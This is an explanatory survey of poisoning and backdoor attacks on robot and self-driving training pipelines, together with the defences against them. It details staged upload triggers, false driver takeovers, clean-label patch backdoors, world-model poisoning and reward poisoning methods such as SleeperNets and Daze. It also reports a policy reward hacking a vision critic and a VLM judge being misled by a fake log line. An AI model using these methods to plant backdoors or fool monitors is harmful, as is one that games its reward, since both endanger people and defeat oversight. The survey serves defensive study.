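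In one set of tests, the team poisoned 1% of the pool, and the model chose 10% of the pool for labelling. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, random selection picked 9% of the poisoned images. Least-confidence selection, which takes the images for which the model's top answer has the lowest probability, picked 82%. Poisoned images therefore made up about 8% of the data chosen for training, which was 8.2 times their share of the pool. The maximum possible was 10 times.

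The attack success rates below come from the same tests. "Margin" selects images for which the two most probable answers are closest.

| Images | Random selection | Margin | Entropy | Least confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 38% | 48% | 52% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 22% | 27% | 34% | 35% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 84% | 91% | 94% | 94% |

Zhi and colleagues highlight a success rate of up to 94% and a 43% improvement over random selection. The 94% comes from house numbers, where the backdoor already worked 84% of the time with random selection, so uploading more poison added little. CIFAR-10 is better evidence that selection matters, because it more than doubled the success rate there. A second type of trigger did much worse, with a success rate that never rose above 10% on house numbers, even when the team forced every poisoned image into training.

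The attacker in these tests had a full copy of the model and could alter images in the pool, which is dataset-level control. The tests used only tiny digital images, and nobody put a striped object in front of a camera. A person on a pavement also cannot try hundreds of versions of a scene and check the model's uncertainty after each one.

The attack's advantage depended on access to the victim model. When the team prepared the images on a different model, the victim model selected them about as often as random selection would have. Images that confuse one network often don't confuse another, even if both are equally accurate.

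A trigger classifier for tyres may be easier to satisfy, because almost any competent classifier will recognise a real tyre. The attacker would need to know that the fleet is looking for tyres, but not how its network works inside. The American version is harder to satisfy because it also requires uncertainty, and making a scene uncertain in just the right way requires access to the model.

### Mixing the rules at random

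To test a simple defence, Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, trained a classifier that selected one example at a time for labelling. Before each selection, the attacker added an example that lay exactly on the classifier's current boundary between two classes and was expected to teach it as little as possible. The selected examples were labelled honestly.

With strict uncertainty sampling, the classifier always requested a label for the attacker's example, since no other example could be more uncertain. On artificial data with two measurements per example, the attack lowered the classifier's accuracy for the first 15 requests, but accuracy recovered after that. By then the dividing line was nearly right, and correctly labelled examples on the line may even have helped refine it. The attack delayed learning for much longer on the harder task of telling handwritten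 fives from sixes.

The team then randomized how the classifier picked each example. With probability *p*, it chose the example expected to improve it most, and otherwise it chose the most uncertain one. Under attack, accuracy improved as *p* rose from 0.25 to 0.75. Without an attack, the value of *p* made little difference, so the protection had almost no downside. A classifier that chose examples entirely at random also resisted the attack but learned less well when there was none.

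This attacker wanted to slow learning, not plant a backdoor. The classifier recovered because further accurate labels corrected its dividing line, but such labels may not remove a backdoor. The experiment is therefore better evidence for mixed selection than for the idea that poisoned models recover by themselves.

ALA's results also support mixing selection rules. The attacker prepared images to have high entropy, and least-confidence selection, which measures something similar, picked many of them. Margin selection picked only 27% of the same poisoned images on CIFAR-10. Zhi and colleagues suggest that developers combine several rules or switch between them at random.

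If a fleet's maker fills 30 of its 60 daily places from the tyre rule and 30 with random clips, the attackers' expected share falls by about half, from 17% to 8%. However, the maker also loses half of the genuine tyre clips. The random clips may be more useful as counterexamples than for diluting the attackers' share, because they include uneventful encounters with cones, which a hard-braking rule does not capture.

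Ren and colleagues propose a stricter mixture, which keeps only examples that two dissimilar selection programs both rank highly. Together with a check for suppliers whose data is selected suspiciously often, it reduced the enrichment of insecure code from 6.67 to zero. The mixture worked because text tailored to one program usually got a mediocre score from the other. It would do less against a staged tyre, because the tyre is real and both programs should recognise it.

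### Secrecy, limits and review

An attacker has to know which scenes the fleet's cars will upload, because a scene staged on a wrong guess won't be collected. *CoLA* (2026) notes that data-curation services often disclose their general method, but this does not reveal which examples they select. Similarly, Tesla's patent explains how a trigger classifier works but not what Tesla's classifiers currently target.

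In *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) accept that secrecy alone is unreliable and that a determined attacker may learn everything about a model. They think the attacker is less likely to also know a separate detector running alongside it. A carmaker could apply this by keeping its checks on uploaded clips separate from the rule that selects the clips, so that a leak of one does not expose the other.

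Upload rules are harder to exploit when they change. Karpathy describes sending new classifiers to cars wirelessly and collecting clips within minutes, without updating the driving software. A car might store 100 classifiers and run 40 at a time, swapping them periodically. A car that passes a staged tyre would have a 40% chance of running the tyre classifier. Swapping gives little protection against an object that stays in place, however. If ten cars pass it and each runs a random 40, the chance that at least one is running the tyre classifier is over 99%.

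Rate limits have the same weakness. With one upload every 30 minutes, starting after 20 minutes of driving, an owner who drives for two hours a day could supply at most four clips a day to a rule, so supplying ten staged clips a day would take three cars. But hundreds of cars pass a tyre left beside a busy road, each well within its own limit. A limit per place would help more. If the maker kept only the best clip from each place every ten minutes across the whole fleet, one object could supply no more than 144 clips a day, and removing near-identical clips could reduce that to a handful.

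The remaining check is the people who look at the clips, and Tesla has employed many of them. *Tesla FSD is so good its trainers won't ride in it* (Weisberger, 2026) relays a Reuters report based on interviews with nine former data labellers, whose work included reviewing FSD footage. Where a rule is narrow enough for ten staged clips to matter, one person can watch everything it uploads, because sixty 30-second clips take half an hour. That person should easily notice a blue square that appears in one clip out of six.

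Whether a reviewer catches a staged scene depends on what they are looking for. The check in Karpathy's patent is whether a clip shows what the rule was meant to find, so a clip of a real tyre passes even if someone staged it. Reviewers who see clips one at a time, mixed with thousands from other rules, may never notice that the same square keeps appearing. They would be much more likely to notice if they saw each day's clips from one rule side by side, with the places and times attached.

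## Driver takeovers and operator corrections as false lessons

A car owner can influence training without staging a scene. Karpathy's upload rules can require that the self-driving feature has recently disengaged, so a driver who grabs the wheel may help a clip qualify for upload, labeled with their own steering. Robot operators can often influence training more directly, because some systems train on every correction they make. Most of these training methods assume that the person who intervenes is right, or at least means well.

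### From a steering correction to a training example

Driver takeovers help correct a weakness in behavioural cloning, which is plain imitation learning from recordings. A policy trained only on good driving has few examples of a car drifting towards the kerb. If the car drifts a little, the view is unlike the training data, so the policy makes a bigger mistake and the car ends up somewhere even less familiar.

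DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, collects the missing examples by letting the half-trained policy drive. At each moment, the system randomly chooses whether the car carries out the human's action or the policy's, and it chooses the policy's more often in each successive round. Either way, it adds the human's action to the dataset, and it retrains the policy after each round. The policy therefore reaches the situations its own mistakes lead to and learns what a person would do there.

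People find this hard because the car only sometimes follows their commands. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (2021) cites work by Laskey and colleagues showing that such methods can produce wrong labels and a poor policy. In *HG-DAgger* (human-gated DAgger), Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) therefore let the driver decide when to switch control. The driver takes over whenever the car seems to be getting into danger and later hands control back. The system adds only the driver's actions during these takeovers to the training data.

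The team tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road full of stationary cars, in simulation and with a real car that drove around simulated obstacles. Each policy started with 10,000 recorded human actions and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger or behavioural cloning, and had fewer collisions and road departures.

The algorithm defines danger only by the driver's judgement. Kelly and colleagues also point out that a human has information that the policy lacks. A driver may brake because of a siren that no camera records, so a genuine takeover can have no visible cause. A false takeover may look the same.

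False takeovers could also distort the safety threshold that HG-DAgger learns. The policy consists of several networks, and the method uses their disagreement as a measure of doubt. It sets the threshold to the average doubt at the most recent quarter of takeovers. A future car might switch to a more cautious controller when doubt exceeds that threshold. Someone who kept taking over when the networks agreed would lower the threshold and cause needless switches, though nobody seems to have tested this.

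### Extra weight for corrections

Corrections are scarce and expensive, so developers try to make fuller use of each one. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes two methods for doing this. Sirius treats a takeover as a sign of how much the human trusts the robot and reweights the collected data accordingly. HIL-SERL stores corrections in two training datasets, one of demonstrations and one of the robot's own experience.

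A takeover can also change what the policy learns about the moments before it. A method called RLIF gives the robot a negative reward for whatever it was doing when the human stepped in. In *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a user can stop a robot and type what it should have done. A language model then replaces the robot's last few actions in the training data with the action that best fits the user's words. With either method, someone who interrupts a correctly working robot could teach it to avoid the right action.

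*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA that the robot company Physical Intelligence has trained to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes used in a factory. A second network, the value function, estimates from camera images how far the robot is from finishing. An action is labelled "Advantage: positive" in the training data if it leaves the robot better off than expected by a sufficient margin, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The policy learns from both kinds of action. When the robot is working, it can always be given the "positive" label, which steers it towards the better actions.

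Human corrections are automatically marked positive, whatever the value function estimates. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable "if we assume that human experts always provide good corrective actions", but acknowledge that even expert operators cannot guarantee consistent quality. Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, follow the same rule with a humanoid robot that restocks crisps in a supermarket. They set the threshold so that 40% of the data counts as positive, but they count every correction as positive regardless of the threshold.

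The value function might have exposed some bad corrections, since a movement that takes the robot away from its goal should get a low estimate. The automatic mark removes that check. A developer could keep the mark for most corrections and send those with low estimates to a reviewer.

In AgiBot's 96-robot experiment, the team used HG-DAgger to prepare the policies and filtered the operators' corrections. According to *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the team kept corrections only from episodes that ended in success. It skipped the start of each takeover, when operators often hesitate or jerk the controls, and used a correction only if the human stayed in control for the following second. A sustained false movement could still pass these filters if the operator then finished the task.

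Another filter excluded samples on which the current policy had an unusually high error. The error is high when the policy would have acted differently from the human, which happens with both false corrections and honest corrections of real mistakes. The team warns that a high error does not show that the human was wrong.

### Five false takeovers at a junction

Suppose a fleet has uploaded 100 takeovers from a junction where the correct course is straight ahead. In 95 of them the driver goes straight, and in the other 5 an attacker steers 20 degrees to the left. A policy trained on squared error looks for the angle *a* that minimises

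Σ (*a* − *a*ᵢ)²,

where the *a*ᵢ are the recorded angles. The answer is their average, (95 × 0 + 5 × 20) / 100 = 1 degree, which would hardly matter.

A policy trained to reproduce the distribution of human actions would swerve 20 degrees in 5% of its attempts. Many newer robot policies, including AgiBot's and Physical Intelligence's, are closer to this type. They use flow matching, which turns random noise into an action and can represent several ways of doing a task.

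Suppose a situation is so rare that the fleet has only ten takeovers from it, five honest and five false. The average is 10 degrees, enough to carry a car half a lane sideways in about 11 metres. The policy that reproduces the distribution swerves half the time. In a dataset of ten million clips, the five false ones make up only 0.00005%, but in this calculation the policy's behaviour depends on their share of the clips from this situation, which is half.

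Extra weight makes the attacker's position better. Suppose the data for a junction contains *N* recordings of the car correctly going straight by itself and *k* false takeovers, and training counts each takeover *w* times. The false share is then

*wk* / (*wk* + *N*).

If a training set has 95 ordinary recordings and 5 false takeovers, all weighted equally, the false takeovers make up 5% of the total weight. If each takeover counts ten times, their share rises to 50/145, or 34%. HG-DAgger, like a rule that uploads only hard braking, leaves out uneventful crossings, so only the original demonstrations and other people's takeovers would dilute the false ones.

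The calculation treats each situation separately, but a real network generalizes across similar scenes. If the rare situation looks like an ordinary junction, millions of ordinary examples will pull the policy back towards going straight, which gives an attacker another reason to choose a rare cue.

Averaging drivers' actions can produce an unsafe one even when every driver is honest. If half the drivers pass a fallen branch on the left and half on the right, the average path leads into the branch. Sala Sisó and colleagues warn that inconsistent demonstrations can leave a robot with an "averaged, ineffective action" and recommend collecting consistent ones.

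### What careless corrections reveal

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which people deliberately gave a robot or car false takeovers and then measured what it learned. *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (2019) noted that earlier methods made "the strong assumption of a cooperating human supervisor", but its human adversaries disturbed a robot's grasps so that it would learn to grip more firmly, which is close to the opposite of poisoning.

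Studies of honest but careless supervisors provide indirect evidence. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) asked eight people familiar with remote control to supervise a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. They used a separately trained expert policy to judge about 40,000 steps of human control. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal than when the human stepped in. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of cases.

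Four people then supervised the training of six methods on two simulated tasks. HG-DAgger learned a partly successful policy, but it copied the poor corrections too closely and did worse than the team's own method, Q-OIL. Q-OIL encourages the robot to try actions like the human's by giving it a small bonus for them, but measures later progress by the task's own reward. Two other methods that used rewards failed to learn in the available time, so using a reward was not enough by itself.

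Honest but careless people make mistakes in many directions, and much of that error cancels out in training. An attacker would repeat the same error beside the same object, which gives the policy a consistent pattern to learn. So although the experiment shows that a policy can copy bad corrections, it probably understates what the same number of malicious ones could do. Gao and colleagues state that adding corrections to the dataset helps only when they are accurate and cover the relevant failures.

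### A red patch that means "accelerate"

A stronger attacker edits the demonstrations directly. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tested a clean-label backdoor on one task, the video game Car Racing. The policy sees images of 96 × 96 pixels and chooses between accelerating, braking, turning left, turning right and doing nothing. The team added a red patch of 3 × 3 pixels, about 0.1% of the image, to frames in which the demonstrator accelerated, and left every action unchanged.

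Poisoning 5% of the acceleration frames, or 2.31% of the whole dataset, was enough to make the policy accelerate in response to the red patch. Over ten training runs, the poisoned policy accelerated in 96% of images with the patch, compared with 31% for a clean policy. Without the patch, its average score was 839, against 841 for the clean policy, so an ordinary test drive would not have exposed the poisoning. The score remained fairly stable until 70% to 80% of the acceleration frames were poisoned, and collapsed at 100%.

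A patch of random grey noise worked 80% of the time at the same poisoning rate, and nearly always once 20% to 25% of the acceleration frames contained it. Making the red patch larger than about 5 × 5 pixels did not make the attack more effective.

The damage depended heavily on timing. Showing the red patch at up to 100 random moments lowered the score only from 833 to 795, since accelerating on a straight road does little harm. Showing it when the policy very strongly favored a different action, such as turning, lowered the score to −4,732. With the same timing, the noise patch lowered the score from 858 to 577.

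These results agree with the junction calculation. The patch appeared in a small part of the dataset, but every frame that contained it had the same answer. A car owner could try to create the same link by accelerating whenever a certain object was in view. That link would be harder to learn, because a real object changes size and position as the car approaches, while Kalra and colleagues put their patch in the same corner every time. They also inserted the patch digitally during the test drives and could read the policy's output to choose when to insert it.

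### Safe recordings that corrupt a learned simulator

Robot makers also buy recordings from companies whose operators control robots remotely. A buyer can watch these recordings and reject any that show dangerous behaviour. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) studies a malicious supplier whose recordings show only safe behaviour but become harmful when the buyer feeds them into a world model.

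A world model is a learned simulator. Some world models take a few video frames and a written instruction, and generate a video of a robot carrying out the instruction. Another program infers the robot's movements from the video, and the video and movements together become a new demonstration. Other world models predict the robot's camera view after a given action, so a policy can be trained inside them. Both kinds save money because one real recording can produce many artificial ones.

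The supplier in the study makes changes to the video frames that are too small for people to notice. The attack on instruction-following world models searches for changes that make the model process a safe instruction as it would a dangerous one. If the buyer asks for a video of a robot putting a toy train into a gift box, the model may show the robot putting in a bomb instead.

The team tested this on Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a publicly available world model, with nine dangerous objects in simulated scenes. They made 20 videos for each object and setting. The table shows how often the robot in the video did the dangerous thing, averaged over the nine objects.

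| Camera position | Attack, vague instruction | Attack, specific instruction | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly different from training | 42% | 26% | 1% |
| Same as in training | 15% | 4% | 1% |

Success rates varied widely around the averages. With the unfamiliar camera position and a vague instruction, the attack worked every time with a gun but only once in 20 attempts with a bottle of oil. A buyer can write specific instructions, but the supplier chooses the scene and the camera position. In the videos, objects sometimes appeared from nowhere, or the robot held them in impossible ways. The team did not train a VLA on these videos because their quality was too poor, so the attack is still a proof of concept for VLAs.

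The team carried out the full attack, through to a trained policy, with the other type of world model on a simple simulated navigation task. They altered 5% of the starting images and added a trigger to them. When the world model started from one of these images, its predictions broke down unless the policy chose the attacker's action, so the policy learned to choose it. When the finished policy later saw the trigger in the original simulator, it moved towards the lower right and failed the task. Without the trigger, it performed as well as a clean policy.

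The supplier needs full access to the buyer's world model to calculate the changes, but many robot makers will probably use a public model because training a large one is so expensive. The attack, like the cones hidden by image shrinking, works because people check something other than what the policy trains on. A buyer should therefore inspect the generated videos too. Rathbun and colleagues found existing automatic filters unreliable or useless for this, though a person watching the videos would notice a bomb in a gift box.

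### Screening drivers, operators and clips

Little is publicly known about how Tesla handles takeovers. Teslarati reported, based on a forum thread, that cars running software from 2017 logged every time a driver overrode Autopilot with the steering wheel, the brake or the control stalk. Logged takeovers are not necessarily used for training, and a driver may take over simply to stop at a petrol station. Tesla's statement that FSD learns from "high quality and safe driving" implies some selection, but does not explain how Tesla decides that a driver was right.

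A maker could grade drivers and train only on clips from the good ones. This would exclude reckless drivers, but a patient attacker can drive well for months and make one false takeover in 500, which would barely affect their average grade. Grading also requires linking each clip to its driver. Tesla says its Fleet Learning clips are not linked to drivers, so the car itself would have to apply the grade before uploading. A company that employs its robots' operators can more easily compare one person's corrections with everyone else's.

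Agreement between people is harder to fake. The maker could show the moments before a takeover to three independent reviewers and ask each what the car should do. If 5% of reviewers were malicious and worked together, they would hold a majority on about 0.7% of these three-person panels. The reviews would help most in rare situations, where the five honest takeovers cannot outvote the five false ones but new reviewers can.

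Requiring strict agreement would reject useful corrections, because people can disagree for good reasons. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that humans and the trained robot often preferred different solutions that both worked, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. Reviewers may also reject an honest takeover whose cause was outside the camera's view.

Automatic screening can use the data itself. *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that weights each demonstration and excludes those that appear adversarial. *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (2022) assumes that an attacker can change samples in any way, but that the changed samples make up less than half of the data. A fleet's whole dataset would easily meet that condition, but the data for a rare situation might not.

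The timing of a takeover is another possible clue, because people tend to step in after a robot has stopped making progress. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a model that predicts takeovers from stalled progress, but it missed 39% of the honest takeovers in new data. A maker that rejected every takeover the model failed to predict would lose those honest ones too. The model may be more useful for choosing clips for human review.

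Reviewers need to ask why the driver intervened, as well as whether the clip is clear and complete. In the junction example, a reviewer who sees a sudden swerve to the left on an empty road should reject the clip. Hard braking beside a parked van is more difficult to judge, because a child might have been about to step out.

Finally, a maker can exclude clips that show traffic violations. A program can compare the car's path with a map and flag speeding, running a red light or crossing a solid line. That would catch a swerve into the oncoming lane, but not needless slowing or an unnecessary turn into a side street, because these can be legal. It would also discard some of the best lessons, because a driver may have to cross a solid line to avoid a crash. Clips of avoided crashes are rare enough for a person to check each one.

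## False rewards and success signals in robot reinforcement learning

Reviewing takeovers protects a policy that learns by copying people. A robot that learns by reinforcement depends on its reward instead, so an attacker who can falsify the reward can corrupt what the robot learns without moving its arm. A simulator tracks the position of every object and can calculate the reward exactly, but in the real world a person or an automated system has to judge each attempt.

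### Who decides that an attempt worked

The simplest way to detect success is with a sensor. A switch can detect that a drawer is shut, and a scale under a shelf can detect that a carton has been placed on it. But anyone who can reach the shelf can set off the scale. If a robot drops a carton and a helpful shopper puts it on the shelf, the scale records a success even though the robot failed. A malicious shopper could do the same thing repeatedly, and would need to control only the physical scene.

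People judge outcomes that are harder to measure, as AgiBot's operators did in *Learning from Fleet Experience*. A false success in that system might do more damage than one bad example normally would, because each failure makes the policy train on similar moments from successful episodes. Suppose an operator marks a fumbled carton as a success. The program matches moments by camera images and joint positions, so the next time a robot fumbles a carton the same way, the closest match may well be the earlier fumble, and the policy would train on it. This follows from the published algorithm, but the team did not test the effect of false successes. The program keeps only recent successes, so the false one would eventually drop out, though possibly after the policy has learned the fumble.

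A vision model can supply rewards without an operator, which makes it attractive for a large fleet. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes VLAC, which compares two camera images with a written goal and estimates how much progress the robot has made and whether it has finished. With VLAC supplying the reward, success on four real-world tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. Anyone who can change what appears in the camera images may be able to influence the reward.

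### How many false marks a bad action needs

Suppose a robot can grip a carton from the side, which works 80% of the time, or from the top, which works 50% of the time. Each success earns a reward of 1 and each failure 0, so the average reward equals the success rate and the robot learns to use the side grip. Now somebody records a fraction *q* of the top grip's failures as successes. Its average reward becomes

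0.5 + 0.5*q*,

which exceeds 0.8 when *q* is greater than 0.6. The attacker has to falsify more than 30 marks in every 100 top grips.

One dishonest operator in a fleet would struggle to do this. If the attacker controls the marks of one robot in 16, and all the robots use the top grip equally often, *q* is at most 1/16 and the top grip's score rises only to 53%. The attacker would need to control the marks of ten of the 16 robots. But if only one robot handles a certain kind of carton, all the fleet's evidence about that kind comes from that robot's marks.

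Researchers call this reward poisoning. The attacker chooses a target policy π† and replaces the true rewards *r* with false ones *r̂*, so that π† has the highest expected reward. The total change,

*C* = Σ |*r* − *r̂*|,

has to stay within a budget.

The attacker can also record the side grip's successes as failures. If a fraction *p* of them is falsified, the side grip's average reward is 0.8(1 − *p*), which falls below 0.5 when *p* exceeds 0.375. This again takes more than 30 false marks per 100 grips, but the attacker soon has few successes left to falsify, because the robot rarely tries the side grip any more. Inflating the top grip's reward instead requires the attacker to keep falsifying failures, because the robot then uses that grip constantly and it still fails half the time.

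Judging some of the attempts a second time would expose either attack, provided that the second judge works independently of the first. If the top grip's success rate is inflated just enough to match the better grip's, 30 of the 80 successes recorded per 100 attempts are false. Checking ten of those recorded successes at random would miss every false one less than 1% of the time. A developer who checks only successes would never find the second attack, because all of its false results are recorded as failures.

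### When rewards are cheap to poison

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) identifies when the lower-cost kind of attack is possible. It calls a decision problem attackable if an attacker can make the learner follow π† in all but a shrinking share of training episodes while the total cost *C* grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The attack must work against any learner that would otherwise approach the best policy over time.

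Their result covers linear problems, in which a list of *d* features, φ(*s*, *a*), describes each action *a* in each state *s*. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, φ(*s*, *a*) · θ, and the chances of reaching each next state are also linear in them. The attacker looks for false weights θ† that meet three conditions at every step, in every state that π† visits:

- *Q*†(*s*, π†(*s*)) ≥ *Q*†(*s*, *a*) + ε for every other action *a*
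- φ(*s*, π†(*s*)) · θ† = φ(*s*, π†(*s*)) · θ
- ‖θ†‖ ≤ √*d*

*Q*† is the total current and future reward the learner would expect under the false weights. The first condition requires the attacker's action to look better than every alternative by at least ε. The second leaves the reward for that action unchanged, so the attacker doesn't have to alter any rewards once the learner complies. The third limits the size of the false weights. If ε* is the largest ε that satisfies all three, the problem is attackable if and only if ε* > 0. Standard software can calculate ε* for problems with a finite number of states and actions.

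In the carton example, a learner that estimates the two grips separately is attackable. The attacker leaves the top grip at 0.5 and reports 0 for the side grip, so ε* is at least 0.5.

Now suppose the learner predicts success from grip force alone, which is 0.8 for a firm grip and 0.5 for a gentle one. The true weight on force is 1, and the attacker wants the learner to choose the gentle grip. If the attacker leaves the gentle grip's reward at 0.5, the false weight must also be 1, so the firm grip still looks better by 0.3 and ε* is −0.3. The gentle grip would look better only if the weight were negative, and to achieve that the attacker would have to falsify the gentle grip's results as well as the firm grip's throughout training.

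The team tested the condition on three simulated tasks: a running robot, a car in a valley and a pendulum. None of these is linear, so a program first learned an approximate linear description of each. The descriptions varied between runs, so the same task could be classed as attackable in one run and resistant in another. The attacker tried to make the robot run backwards, the car climb the wrong hill and the pendulum stay at a right angle. Within 20,000 episodes, the attack succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases with a positive ε*, depending on the task, and failed in 88% to 93% of the others.

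This attacker could change any reward the learner received, which is far more control than one operator has. The guarantee applies to the linear description rather than the original task, and no such description is known for the reward that a VLA earns. The result is therefore more useful for explaining why some problems resist attack than for certifying that a robot does. Resistance means only that the attack requires more tampering as training continues, so an attacker might still succeed in a short training run.

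### SleeperNets and the range check

Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, used false rewards to plant a backdoor. Their attacker has broken into the computer that trains the policy. After an episode ends, the attacker adds a trigger to a few of the recorded observations and replaces the reward at those moments. In its basic form, the false reward is

1[*a* = *a*⁺] − γ*V*(*s*′).

The first term is 1 if the policy took the attacker's chosen action *a*⁺, and 0 otherwise. In the second term, *V*(*s*′) is the reward the policy can expect from the next state onwards, and γ is a factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning adds the expected future reward to the immediate reward, and the second term cancels that future reward. The total is therefore 1 for the attacker's action and 0 for any other, even if the attacker's action causes a crash. The attacker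 also corrects the reward one step earlier to keep the policy's ordinary behaviour intact.

The attack success rate was 100% in all six simulated tasks, including motorway merging, a car race and Bitcoin trading. Without the trigger, the poisoned policies earned at least 96.5% of the normal reward. In the game Breakout, the poisoning rate was as low as 0.001%.

However, cancelling out future rewards can require false rewards far outside the normal range. In the game Q*bert, where ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, the attack produced values from about −5 to +6. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, note that a simple range check would detect these without any false alarms. When they confined the rewards to the normal range, SleeperNets succeeded only 1.5% of the time in motorway merging. AgiBot's 16-robot system gives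 a reward of only 0 or 1 at the end of an attempt, so a reward of −5 would be obvious.

The same paper presents Q-Incept, an attack that passes the range check by also changing recorded actions. It finds moments when the policy's action worked well, adds the trigger, and replaces the recorded action with the attacker's. The training program then credits the good result to an action the policy never took. Q-Incept succeeded every time in five of seven simulated tasks and 62% of the time in motorway merging. A copy of the robot's commands stored where the intruder cannot reach it should expose the changed actions.

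*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoors on a small wheeled robot, with a printed patch on the floor as the trigger. The SleeperNets attack worked in 21.3% of trials. The robot also navigated by lidar, and the patch did not control the lidar readings, which varied from trial to trial. The paper's own method trained the policy on many versions of the patch and poisoned the 5% of training steps with the most influence on learning. It worked in 83.5% of trials, and without the patch the robot reached its goal almost as often as a robot with an unpoisoned policy. Although the patch was physical, the team poisoned the training steps digitally. Their method also trained the policy directly towards the attacker's action, which requires control of the training run.

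### Making the right action fail

In environment poisoning, an attacker leaves the rewards alone and changes what happens after an action. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020) showed that this is harder than changing rewards and sometimes impossible. An extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), found that attacks are more efficient when they change both.

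*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called Daze, in which a malicious developer distributes a robot simulator. The victim calculates the rewards separately, and the attacker neither sees nor changes them. In the robot tests, the simulator showed the trigger in about 1% of steps. If the policy responds with the action the attacker wants, the simulator skips that action and lets the policy continue normally. If the policy chooses any other action, the simulator carries out random actions for several steps, which usually ruins the attempt. The policy therefore learns that the attacker's chosen action is the safest response to the trigger. A range check on the rewards can't detect the attack because every reward is correct for what happened in the simulator.

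The Daze attack succeeded in 92% to 99% of cases across three standard simulated robots. The team also trained two policies in simulation and transferred them to real robots. When the trigger appeared, a wheeled robot accelerated into another robot at a junction, and a robot carrying a ball turned sharply, crashed and dropped it. The physical runs were only demonstrations, and the success rates for the two tasks, 92% and 93%, were measured in simulation. The team recommends simulators whose code the buyer can inspect. But even in code that can be inspected, an attacker could hide Daze among the random disturbances that developers add to make policies more robust.

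A person in a shop could try a crude physical version by nudging the carton whenever the robot grips it from the side near a certain poster, and leaving the top grip alone. By the earlier calculation, spoiling more than three in eight of the side grips that would have worked makes the top grip look better. Every recorded failure would be real, so a second check of the outcome would give the same result. To detect the tampering, a reviewer would have to watch the video and ask why the grip failed. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the attacker would have to stand beside one robot for many attempts without anyone noticing.

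### A detector that rewards the wrong drawer

Vision models produce many false rewards without any attacker. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained on a nut assembly task with a vision-language model's judgement as its only reward. The policy collected more and more reward but never completed the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, and anyone who measured real success would notice it.

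In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that flawed rewards can increase one kind of failure even as the success rate rises, which makes the problem easier to miss. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from a vision model called Robometer. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points. When the simulator supplied the true outcome as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. The team then tested the trained policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each type of policy. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% to 24% after training with Robometer, but only to 10% after training on the true outcome.

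Robometer passed the usual test, scoring a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. Most of the failures were easy to recognise because the attempts had achieved very little. When successes were compared only with wrong-drawer failures, Robometer scored the success higher 54% of the time, little better than the 50% expected by chance.

Under a common form of reinforcement learning, the ideal result gives each attempt a new probability proportional to

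old probability × e^(*r*/β),

where *r* is its score and a large β keeps the policy close to its starting point. With a large β, an outcome becomes more frequent if its average score is above the average for the attempts it competes with. Correct attempts scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32, so training increased both of the first two. A false success can therefore spread without outscoring real ones. It only has to outscore the robot's typical attempt, which early in training is usually poor.

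The team's second task comes closest to showing that staging a scene could steer such a reward. A simulated arm had to stack a bright red cube on a block, with a slightly different red cube nearby as a decoy. With the decoy in one position, training with Robometer raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. When the team swapped the two cubes, training reduced them from 18% to zero. Someone who knew about this weakness could exploit it by moving a cube, although in a fleet, attempts with other arrangements would dilute the effect.

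Luo and colleagues propose a check before training. A developer runs the untrained policy, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and checks whether the wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they compete with. The check correctly predicted the outcome in all nine of the team's studies, and the team made seven of those predictions before training. It took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run, so a person could label the videos by hand.

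Their repair works only in simulation. After each attempt, the program returns every object that the instruction doesn't mention to its original place, redraws the images and uses Robometer to score them again. Opening the wrong drawer then earns little reward, because the new images show that drawer in its original position. This removed the increase in wrong-object failures on both tasks. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object had moved, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

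### Deceiving a detector on purpose

Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, tested whether deliberately false text could mislead vision-language models that judge a robot's progress. They showed three general-purpose models clips of a robot losing progress, and added a line from a fake software log saying that the task was going well. Of the 91 verdicts that GPT-6.1 Sol had got right from the images alone, the false line changed 32, while a neutral line changed none. When the model was warned that the log might be wrong, the false line changed only one.

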